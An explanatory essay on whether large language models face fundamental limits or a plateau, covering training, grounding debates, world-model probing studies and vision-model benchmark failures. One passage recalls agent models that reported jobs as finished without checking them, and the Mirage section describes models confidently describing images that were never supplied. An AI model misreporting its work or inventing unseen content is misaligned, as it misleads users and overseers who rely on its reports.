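# The limits of large language models and the argument that they have plateaued

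## How language models work, and the argument about their limits

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Critics, including linguists, physicists and some of the people who built modern AI, say that these models have no contact with the physical world, produce falsehoods where errors are dangerous, and don't account for the laws and constraints that science and engineering depend on. Many also say that progress has levelled off or soon will.

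The claim that LLMs have a limit is different from the claim that they have stopped improving, but people regularly offer evidence of a limit as though it proved that progress has stopped. Judging either claim requires some understanding of what happens inside a model and around it.

### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for it. The sentence "The bridge can carry forty tonnes." comes to about seven tokens. At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. After "The bridge can carry", it might give "forty" a probability of 2%, because many other words would fit. After "The bridge can carry forty", it might give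 "tonnes" 60%.

In training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that the text really has. The penalty for one token, which researchers call the loss, is

loss = −ln p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

With the invented figures above, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, for "forty" and −ln 0.6, or about 0.5, for "tonnes". The loss is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1. Training averages this loss over trillions of tokens and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal connection weights, to lower the average.

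The formula does not include the bridge itself. If the sentence is wrong and the real bridge gives way at twenty-five tonnes, the model that predicted "forty" still has the lowest loss. But the formula also favours more than parroting. A model that has picked up from earlier paragraphs that this is a wooden footbridge will do better by moving probability away from "forty". A large body of text contains millions of similar cases, so training pushes the model towards keeping track of what the text is about. Critics are correct that the procedure leaves out the real bridge, and defenders are correct that it favours keeping track of the subject.

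Some of the loss will never go away, because the words "The bridge can carry" don't identify the bridge. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a general form of this limit, in which every generative task has a reliability ceiling that no model can exceed. The ceiling depends on how much of the uncertainty about the output the available context can resolve. More context, such as the name of the bridge or an inspection report, removes part of the shortfall, and the rest comes from ambiguity in the task.

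### Later training, images and tools

Engineers call this first and largest stage pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, so it may well respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Further training on sample answers and human ratings turns it into an assistant.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by running code against a set of tests or comparing the final number with a known solution. Training then raises the probability of the kinds of attempt that passed. Code that fails its tests earns no reward, however closely it resembles code on the web, so the common claim that LLMs only learn to imitate text is true of pretraining but not of this stage. This method requires a way to check the answers. Coveney and Highfield (2026)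 argue in *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI* that, outside coding and mathematics, no defined metrics exist for judging whether the explanations of models trained this way are reliable.

Developers also let models use extra computation when they answer. A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it does far more on a problem if it writes several thousand tokens of working before answering than if it answers at once. It can also correct mistakes along the way. OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that does this, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released another, R1, in January 2025.

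Many LLMs are now multimodal, meaning they take in images, audio or video as well as text. In a common design, software cuts an image into a grid of small patches, and an encoder network turns each patch into the same kind of vector that represents a word. The model then processes the patch and word vectors in one sequence, so its input can include both a photograph of the bridge and the sentence about it.

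A model on its own only produces output and cannot look anything up, so engineers surround it with a program called a harness. The harness treats some of the model's text as commands, such as to run a search or execute code, then carries them out and feeds the results back to the model. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only push slips of paper under the door, and the harness to a clerk outside. With a tool, the model can fetch a bridge's load rating from a register instead of producing a likely number.

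The harness can be large. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of code behind its programming assistant, Claude Code, but not the model itself. According to Infobae, researchers at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and UCL in London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. That percentage doesn't measure how much the infrastructure contributes to the assistant's ability. Still, when people say "LLM" they often mean a model plus a lot of ordinary software, so a criticism that is true of the model alone can be false of the whole system.

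### The critics' argument

Put together from its various authors, the case runs like this:

1. LLMs lack grounding: nothing connects their words to the things the words stand for.
2. They hallucinate, which is to say that they present plausible false statements as fact.
3. They do not respect hard constraints, the conditions that every acceptable answer must meet exactly, such as conservation of mass or a load limit.
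4. More scale (bigger models, more data, more computing power) does not cure these faults.
5. Therefore progress has levelled off, or soon will.

Few people hold all five claims. The linguist Emily Bender is known for the one about grounding. In 2021 she, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors described LLMs as "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together linguistic forms based on how those forms combine, without reference to meaning. This is a claim about what the models are, and it supports no definite prediction about their future test scores.

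Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that LLMs lack grounding and that scale will not provide it. Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* reports his comparison of the data that a model and a child take in. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or some 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at two megabytes a second, has taken in close to 100 terabytes through the eyes alone. Raw bytes are a crude measure, since one second of vision mostly repeats the last, but the comparison does undercut the idea that a model has taken in vastly more data than any child. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that LeCun thinks scaling LLMs will not by itself lead to human-level AI. That is different from saying that they have stopped improving, and in 2022 he publicly disputed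 the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall.

In *The wall confronting large language models*, the physicists Coveney and Succi (2025) argue that scale cannot make LLMs accurate enough to meet the standard of reliability that science demands, because the exponents in scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate error to resources, are so small. With an exponent of 0.1, cutting error tenfold takes ten billion times the resources. They also criticize machine learning for taking no account of the underlying physics. They do not claim that progress has stopped, however. They define a wall as the point where more resources make accuracy worse, call the present exponents "wall-free, for now", and regard the debate about a wall as fairly marginal. Their paper covers only LLMs without the later reasoning training, which by October 2026 leaves out most of what people argue about. Coveney and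 Highfield extend the criticism to reasoning models and agents, and assert all of the first four premises in some form, including that current systems fail to capture elementary scientific laws. Succi edited that article for the journal, so the two papers are better read as one line of thought than as independent confirmation.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, comes closest to making the full argument. In his March 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall", he argued that scaling alone would not solve hallucination or abstraction. He was responding, as he recalled in Fortune (2025), to enthusiasm that owed much to OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws. By late 2024, in *CONFIRMED*, he stated outright that LLMs had reached a point of diminishing returns and that there was no principled cure for hallucination in systems that handle only the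 statistics of language. His emphasis has since shifted to returns on capital, which can be poor even if the technology keeps improving. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) grants that there is an argument that things are improving, but says they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

People who reject the argument mostly accept that the faults exist, but say that they are shrinking, that engineers can work around what remains, and that measured progress is fast. *What if generative AI is reaching its limits?* (Kemp, 2025), a research note for the European Parliament, describes optimists who expect accuracy to come from more data and computing power together with outside checks, human or automated. Transformer reports that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies,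 recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps in a loop would go off course. It reported jobs as finished without checking them and lost track of the middle of long ones. His remedy was to add rules outside the model. Coveney and Succi themselves see some merit in this approach. They suggest letting the LLM propose freely while other components evaluate, and cite AlphaEvolve, in which an LLM writes variants of a program and an evolutionary algorithm selects among them.

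### Why a limit is not a plateau

A limit is a fault that no amount of improvement removes. A plateau is a lasting fall of the rate of improvement to near zero, on a named measure over a named period. A little notation keeps them apart. Write the error rate at time t as

E(t) = F + R(t)

where F is the part that nothing can remove and R(t) the part that better models can. To claim a limit is to claim that F is greater than zero. To claim a plateau is to claim that R has stopped falling, or that it has run out and only F is left.

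Suppose that F is 2 wrong answers in a hundred, and that successive models get 30, 12 and 6 wrong. A critic would be right that every one of these models hallucinates and that the fault is permanent, but the error rate still falls by four fifths. The first three premises therefore don't establish the fifth, because ungrounded, hallucinating, law-breaking models can keep improving as long as R can still fall. Similarly, Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that no heat engine can turn all its heat into work, and engineers went on making better engines for generations.

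Some sceptics draw the same distinction. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize for progress towards general intelligence, regards LLMs as a dead end on the way to human-like intelligence. But he still sees room to make them more powerful, autonomous and useful, according to Afifi-Sabet's paraphrase in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. The theoretical literature draws the distinction too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives five limitations that persist under scaling, including hallucination, and aims to chart both where scaling helps and where it fails. A proof that F is above zero does not show when R will stop falling.

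The fourth premise, that scale does not cure the faults, helps the critics less than it seems to, because the evidence for it is mixed. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a paper on long factual answers, supports it in part. It found that larger models start with gaps in knowledge up to seven times smaller, but that the decay in accuracy over the course of an answer grows up to 39-fold. Yet between two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the share of supported claims on one test rose from 37.1% to 51.7% even though the decay got worse. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) found larger models both more accurate and less uncertain on trivia questions, school mathematics and short programs, and interprets this as better calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Lower uncertainty alone does not establish better calibration, since a model can also become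 more confident in its mistakes.

Even if the premise is true, the conclusion follows only if scale is the sole source of progress, and Marcus now says it is not. In the November 2026 interview that Infobae discusses, he accuses companies of surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023 while telling the public a simpler story about size. If he is right, then his 2022 view that scaling alone would not be enough was correct, but there is also less reason to expect progress to end when scaling does.

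A better version of the argument is based on the rate of progress. The pessimists in Kemp's note say that solutions to the known problems are arriving more slowly, and infer that the approach is nearing its limits. A rate is the right place to start, but the argument depends on measurements, and the note gives none.

Progress could also stall without any of these faults. The developers of a model that had full grounding, never hallucinated and never broke a physical law could still run out of useful training data, electricity or money. Marcus cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family alone cost $10 billion to develop, and warns that many AI companies depend on financing from the chipmaker Nvidia. If that financing ended, progress might stall within a year, but that would not be evidence about whether LLMs understand physical objects such as bridges.

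## Whether words learned from text refer to anything

Critics who say LLMs lack grounding, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for, don't always mean the same connection. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five kinds (referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic) and say that people often conflate them. Referential and sensorimotor grounding matter most for the argument about LLMs, and people tend to confuse both with world models.

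Reference is the relation between a word and what it picks out. "The Forth Bridge" picks out a railway bridge in Scotland, even when the speaker has never been there. A word has sensorimotor grounding if a speaker's use of it draws on seeing and doing, as "grasp" draws on the experience of closing one's fingers around a handle. A world model is an internal representation of how a situation is laid out and how it changes, which a system can use to make predictions.

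An engineer who knows a bridge only from its drawings can refer to it and has a world model of it, and she may be able to predict which girder will fail first. Someone who has walked across the bridge every day for thirty years may have no idea which girder that is. Evidence about whether someone can refer to a thing, has a world model of it, or has seen it therefore doesn't settle the other two questions.

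### Harnad's dictionary

The classic version of the problem comes from a psychologist, Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. His target was symbolic AI, which meant programs that handle tokens by explicit rules. His argument runs:

1. A symbol system manipulates its tokens purely by their shape.
2. People can interpret the whole system as being about something, but that meaning comes from their heads, as it does with the words in a book.
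3. Within the system, explaining one symbol only leads to more symbols.
4. So the symbols have no meaning of their own unless something that is not a symbol connects some of them to the world.

Harnad uses a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese to illustrate how looking up symbols leads only to more symbols, endlessly. Learning Chinese from it as a second language would be very hard, though codebreakers have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way, because they already speak a language and know what people tend to write about. He thinks learning Chinese from it as a first language would be impossible. In a footnote he adds that even the whole of Chinese literature would not help, rejecting in advance the reply that a large enough body of text would solve the problem.

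In Harnad's remedy, a system would first form copies of what reaches its sensors, and then learn detectors for the features that separate, say, horses from everything it might confuse with them. The word "horse" would name whatever sets off the horse detector. Once a system has such a base, it can learn other words from definitions. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes, and who reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra at first sight. Harnad therefore required only that the chain of definitions end in some words grounded in sensory experience.

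Harnad's argument is narrower than its later uses suggest, because he did not count neural networks as symbol systems and proposed them as the means of learning the detectors. An LLM is a neural network whose inputs and outputs are symbols, so it fits neither of his categories neatly. Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the problem for LLMs. The vectors for "horse" and "pony" are close together because the two words occur in similar contexts, so they are not arbitrary in the way a symbol's shape is. But being close to other vectors doesn't obviously connect either one to actual horses.

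Harnad also wrote that, strictly speaking, grounding is a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general. If a program performs well, it doesn't matter whether its symbols mean anything. He suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, but that is a guess about engineering that his dictionary example doesn't establish. A further argument is needed to show that the symbol grounding problem limits what LLMs can do.

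### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, tried to supply one for language models. By form they mean any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between forms and communicative intents, the things that people use language to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, and each pair (e, i) in M matches an expression with an intent that it can evoke. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. Their case then has three premises and a conclusion:

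1. Meaning connects form to something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to recover the connection.
4. So a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller use a thought experiment to argue that form carries too little information to learn meaning from. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, but then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, so it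 replies with the sort of praise B used to send. A may well be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has some sticks and asks for help making a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction has held up poorly. Current chatbots readily give sensible advice about using sticks against a bear. Bender and Koller reasoned that people always find new things to say, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of message and reply. They overlooked how far a system can generalize from form without memorizing. A defender can still say that fluent answers don't amount to meaning. Bender and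 Koller consider a similar response about translation. If systems trained on unpaired texts ever translated as well as those trained on translations, they write, one might conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. But on that view, a lack of meaning no longer predicts that a model will fail at anything in particular.

The premise about training data is also out of date by their own standard. They accept that photographs paired with text contain more than form, and that a learner could get partial grounding from Java code with unit tests. The tests show what a program should return for a given input, provided the learner's developers have equipped it to interpret them. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks goes further, because it applies such tests to the model's own code. So a current LLM has some grounding, in their sense, for programming languages, but it has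 no comparable way to find out what happens when a lorry drives onto a footbridge.

### Replies from philosophy and cognitive science

Researchers have never agreed on whether words learned from text refer to anything. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, about half accepted that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

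One reply is that meaning does not depend on a link to outside objects. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" both mean something, though nobody can point to what they stand for. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that the meaning of a concept comes largely from its role among other concepts. A country could issue postage stamps of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house, and people would still recognize them as stamps, because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. A model that has learned those relations has a good part of the concept. A model can learn them from text because human thought produced the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to a result in physics that a single series of measurements can be enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions.

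This answer about meaning is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the question of reference. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone there knows chemistry, people draw the same inferences from the word "water" as English speakers do, but their word refers to the other liquid. Relations among concepts can therefore be identical while the referents differ. Piantadosi and Hill don't deny that reference matters, but they treat it as one optional part of a concept's role, and accept that text-only models lack some of the other parts.

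*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two cases. In the first, ants leave tracks in the sand that happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and the tracks don't refer to anyone. In the second, a student named Luke texts the same sentence after reading a single line about Peano, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. Luke has said something false about Peano, so he has referred to him, despite having no contact with him and no substantive true belief about him. He can do this because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. The text that a model trains on has the same kind of history, so it is more than bare form. The remaining question is whether the model belongs to a speech community in the way that Luke does.

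Mandelkern and Linzen leave that question open, and their critics focus on it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that people can intend to refer to something whose nature they know nothing about. Luke's ignorance therefore doesn't show that reference is possible without intentions, and a model may have none. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that referring may require a very light, implicit intention to use a word as others do. But they warn against demanding more of models than of small children, who refer successfully without any clear idea of a speech community.

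If they are right, reference is easy to achieve. A model that outputs the wrong load limit for the Forth Bridge has produced a false sentence about the bridge, not a meaningless string. But this is little help to an engineer who needs the correct limit, since a speaker can refer to something and still be wrong about it, as Luke is about Peano.

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a connection between words and the world in a model's training instead. They draw on theories in which an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and was preserved in the system's history for doing so. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, but people who rate its answers can also reward it for getting the facts right, and training on their ratings could favour states that track those facts. They conclude that some LLMs have grounded internal states, but explicitly do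 not claim that the models understand anything. How well this works must depend on the raters, because someone who prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one rewards a state that tracks what sounds convincing.

### Circumventing the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept much of what the defenders observe but reject their conclusion. They claim that LLMs circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it. In their formal scheme, people can arrive at claims about the world by consulting texts or by experiencing the world directly. A model has only the texts, which people have already grounded through perception, reliable channels of information, and the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Because people write about a shared world, their sentences contain regularities that mirror it, and a model can exploit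 these without any contact with that world.

They use this to answer the other accounts. They argue against Piantadosi and Hill that the relations between human concepts come from experience and social practice, so a model that copies those relations has copied only the traces of that experience and practice. Their reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière is that any state which tracks the world does so indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text.

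The description is plausible for a model trained on text alone, but whether "circumvented" differs from "partly solved" depends on what grounding is needed for. A traveller who reads a timetable circumvents the need to watch trains and can still catch one. Floridi and colleagues describe a set of queries for which a model's output stays within what a well-informed person could conclude from reliable sources, and recommend enlarging that set with better data, tools and checks. So even on their view, an ungrounded system can keep improving. They also claim that ungrounded models must hallucinate, and *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) makes the same claim. Supporting it requires evidence about errors as well as an account of reference.

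### Looking for world models inside the network

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues that researchers should settle the matter by studying the models' internal representations, not by thought experiment alone. The best-known study of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, on about 20 million computer-generated games. Each game was a list of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4". The model, Othello-GPT, was never given a board, the rules, or any sign that the squares form a grid. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

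The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that takes the model's internal activity as input and predicts whether each square is black, white or empty. The probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when they attached it to an untrained copy of the model. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so they also altered the internal activity until the probe indicated a disc of the other colour on some square, and then checked which moves the model predicted. The predictions changed to match the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. This worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, which the model cannot have memorized. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that a much simpler probe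 was enough if it was trained to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move rather than whether it was black or white.

This is strong evidence against the idea that prediction from symbols yields only surface statistics. It bears on the claim about world models but hardly at all on reference, because the training games were not played on a physical board and "E3" could refer only to a square in a program. The evidence also comes from a tiny world with fixed rules, which 20 million games cover thoroughly.

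A test on planetary orbits was less encouraging. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in orbits it had not trained on. If it had used Newtonian mechanics to make them, it should have been easy to adapt to a closely related task, such as predicting the force on each planet, but it did poorly even after the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of forces. They then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predicted forces. The program produced a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems, instead of Newton's law, under which the force falls with the square of the distance.

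The model had learned to continue an orbit by some method that did not involve the orbit's cause. Kepler also predicted planetary motion decades before Newton explained it, but his laws were at least the same for every planet. The same researchers tested models trained on Othello and found that, when these got the board wrong, the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the right one. Training had favoured learning only as much about the board as was needed to predict the next move. This doesn't contradict the earlier Othello results, but it shows that whether a model "has a world model" can depend on the purpose.

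The orbital experiment shows that accurate prediction does not imply knowledge of the underlying law. The result may not apply directly to commercial LLMs, which were trained on thousands of textbooks containing Newton's law and can write a program that applies it, while the orbital model was trained only on coordinates. None of this bears on whether words learned from text refer to anything.

Floridi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models link words to their surroundings. The researchers used separate tokens for describing a scene and for ordinary speech, so that the same object had a different token in each. In both text models and models that take images, the presence of an object in the scene raised the probability the model gave to the matching word by more than the co-occurrence of the two tokens would explain. The researchers traced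 the effect to components in the middle layers that collect information from the scene and pass it to the point where the model predicts the word. Disabling some of these components made the predictions worse. Floridi and colleagues object that the scene is itself only more tokens or pixels. That's a fair point about reference, but the mechanism is what one would hope to find in a system that has to match words to a real scene.

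### A blind speaker and a camera

When a person blind from birth says that ripe tomatoes are red, almost everyone would agree that her word "red" refers to red. She defers to sighted people about which things are red. Similarly, many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech but still mean elms when they talk about elms. She may also know that orange is closer to red than to blue. But she lacks the sensorimotor grounding of the word. So if an argument that LLMs can't refer relies only on their never having seen anything, it also implies that she can't talk about colours.

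Critics reasonably answer that she has other senses. She knows surfaces by touch and tomatoes by taste, and "red" can inherit some grounding from these, as "zebra" does from "horse". An LLM trained on text has no such sensory grounding. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a human who lacks it too. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the outside world only through a screen of text, which he answers by brainwave. He gradually learns to use the text competently. They expect most people to say that Izzy can refer to Peano. If he can, reference doesn't require sensory contact. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out of the chamber, so the case can't show that a system without intentions would refer as well.

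Text captures the structure of colour surprisingly well. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues in which a model trained only on text recovered the main geometry of colour space, meaning which colours lie near which. In work by Patel and Pavlick from the same year, language models needed only a few grounded examples to line up their own structure with the real one. So for colours at least, a text-only model seems to learn most of the relations from text and to need only a few labelled examples to connect them to the colours themselves. It is harder to say whether this holds for weight, balance or friction, which people write about much less precisely.

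Theories differ on whether adding a camera would connect a model's words to things in the world. Harnad remarks that the image in a camera no more means its object than a shape on the retina does. His standard is whether the system can tell things apart, identify them and describe them, so a model that reliably names the horses in front of its camera has met part of it. Bender and Koller accept that pictures paired with text can teach some meaning, but they also stress interaction, citing Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television and didn't learn German from it, despite the pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient. It isn't sufficient because a model can learn which image vectors go with which word vectors without either being about anything.

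Floridi and colleagues argue that camera images do not connect a model's words to the world, because a picture file is a representation and not an experience. They say the same of a robot's sensor readings. This reasoning seems to rule out human sight too, since the optic nerve also delivers signals rather than objects. They would answer that people experience the world as well as receiving signals from it, but they give no test for whether a machine has experience, and they concede that philosophers still dispute whether richer contact through sensors and movement could ever be enough. An engineer deciding whether to let a model inspect a bridge does not need to settle that dispute, only to know whether the model can tell a crack in a girder from a shadow.

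## Perception and physical reasoning

A multimodal model inspecting a bridge needs three abilities. It has to read the image well enough to tell a crack in a girder from a shadow, reason about space to judge which of two cracks is nearer the support, and predict physical events, such as whether the girder will hold when a lorry crosses. A model can be good at the first and poor at the other two, although people often treat all three as a single ability. Researchers have tested image reading many times and spatial reasoning less often, and they have rarely compared models with people on physical prediction.

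### From pixels to vectors

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. One common open design turns it into input for a language model like this:

1. Software shrinks the picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide.
2. A first layer turns the 588 numbers in each patch (14 × 14 × 3) into one vector and adds information about where the patch was.
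3. An encoder network updates each patch's vector using the others, so that a grey patch can come to represent part of a girder.
4. A small connecting network converts the results into vectors of the size that the language model takes.

Newer models accept larger pictures, often by cutting them into tiles, but they can still lose detail at each stage. When the software shrinks a photograph of a whole bridge, a hairline crack may vanish, and later stages cannot recover it. The encoder can also lose small differences that remain after shrinking. For example, if a clock's minute hand is 50 pixels long, its tip moves about 5 pixels in one minute (2π × 50 / 60), which is less than the width of a patch.

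The details an encoder preserves depend on its training. Developers have often trained encoders to match pictures with captions from the web. Someone who captions a photograph "vintage clock on a kitchen wall" rarely adds that the time is 4:37, so an encoder can discard the angle of the hands and still match pictures with captions almost as well.

The language model is another source of error. It is already very good at predicting text before it is given any images, and the wording of a question often makes one answer likely. For example, "yellow" is usually the right answer to "What colour is the banana?", so a model that relies on the wording will answer incorrectly when the picture shows a green banana.

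### Shapes, clocks and gauges

*Vision Language Models are Blind* (2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of tests for vision-language models (VLMs), which take in both pictures and text. According to *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026), a model had to count how often two lines cross, name the letter inside a red circle, follow a coloured route across a metro-style map, or tell whether circles overlap. The drawings were plain shapes, so that neither context nor general knowledge would help.

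Developers have since replaced the models behind those results several times. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested counting, among other skills, on 250 scientific figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 89.2% of the counting questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 76.1%, though GPT-5.2 was slightly better at calculating from values in a chart. Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller Google model, scored only 27.2% across all question types. The scientific figures differ from BlindTest's drawings, so these results don't prove that every failure from 2024 is gone, but "blind" is no longer a fair description of the best models.

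Errors in reading analogue clocks have been harder to fix. ClockBench, a test from 2025, has four questions about each of 180 clock designs. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the questions involve reading the time if the clock shows a valid one, adding or subtracting time, rotating a hand by some angle, and converting to another time zone. People read valid clocks correctly about 90% of the time. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the best model in March 2026, GPT-5.4 High, reached 50.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 got 8.9%, although it was among the strongest models at the time on most other tests.

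The sizes of the errors reveal more than the scores. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from one hour to about three. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* notes that random guessing on a twelve-hour dial would produce an error of about three hours. A slightly blurred picture would put a model off by only a few minutes, so an error of hours suggests that the model confused the two hands or did not use their positions at all.

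Writing out more reasoning did not help most of the earlier models. On ClockBench's older leaderboard, the version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL that reasons at length scored 14.4%, while the version that answers directly scored 39.4%. GPT-5 High scored 11.1% and GPT-5 Chat 32.8%. ClockBench suggests that the task may require reasoning in visual space rather than in text, which would explain why thousands of words of reasoning could lower a model's score. If the encoder has lost the angle of a clock hand, or the model has misread it, further text only builds on the error.

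Training on more clocks has not fully solved the problem either. According to Stanford HAI, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 5,000 synthetic clock images. The models improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs, distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the hour hand with the minute hand, it also became worse at judging which way the hands pointed. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty is combining several visual cues, not a shortage of examples.

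Yet ClockBench scores can also rise quickly. Within OpenAI's series, GPT-5 High got 11.1%, GPT-5.2 High 15% and GPT-5.4 High 50.6%, all in well under a year. That is a large gain on a test where progress had seemed stuck, though the best model is still about 40 percentage points behind people. These figures predate GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) uses both of these newer models, alongside a network built only for reading clocks, to check whether computer-generated clock faces are readable. This suggests some confidence in the models but does not show how they would score on ClockBench.

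Models have improved more at reading pressure gauges than at reading clocks, though the two look similar. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports Google's tests of models that guide robots around industrial sites. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 read 23% of instruments correctly, and version 1.6 read 86%. The figure rose to 93% when the model could zoom in on the dial, mark points on it, and run code to calculate the needle's position between two ticks. Zooming recovers detail that is lost when the picture is shrunk, and the code saves the model from guessing the needle's angle. However, Google designed and graded this test itself, and many gauges have a single needle, so a model can do well on them without learning to tell a clock's two hands apart.

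The same release gives an example of better object recognition. Given a picture of a workbench and a list of things to point to, version 1.6 marked the two hammers and six pairs of pliers, and didn't mark a wheelbarrow, which was on the list but not in the picture. Version 1.5 miscounted the hammers and marked a wheelbarrow.

### Answers without an image

Models can also give detailed answers about images they were never shown. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them with no image attached. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, without mentioning that the image was missing. With the kind of extra instructions testers often add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

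The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose patients from missing images, with 200 requests each for a chest X-ray, brain scan, ECG, tissue slide and photograph of skin. Its common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that requires immediate treatment. A photograph that fails to upload could therefore still lead to a frightening diagnosis.

These mirages also cast doubt on the tests that developers use to show how well their models see. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six well-known benchmarks with and without the images, and calculated

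mirage score = accuracy without the images ÷ accuracy with them

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Guessing explains some of this. Random guesses get a quarter of four-option questions right, so a model that scores 80% with the images would keep 31% of its accuracy by guessing alone. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get half right. But guessing can't explain all of it. The researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and on new questions from the same benchmark it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned to exploit patterns in how the questions were written.

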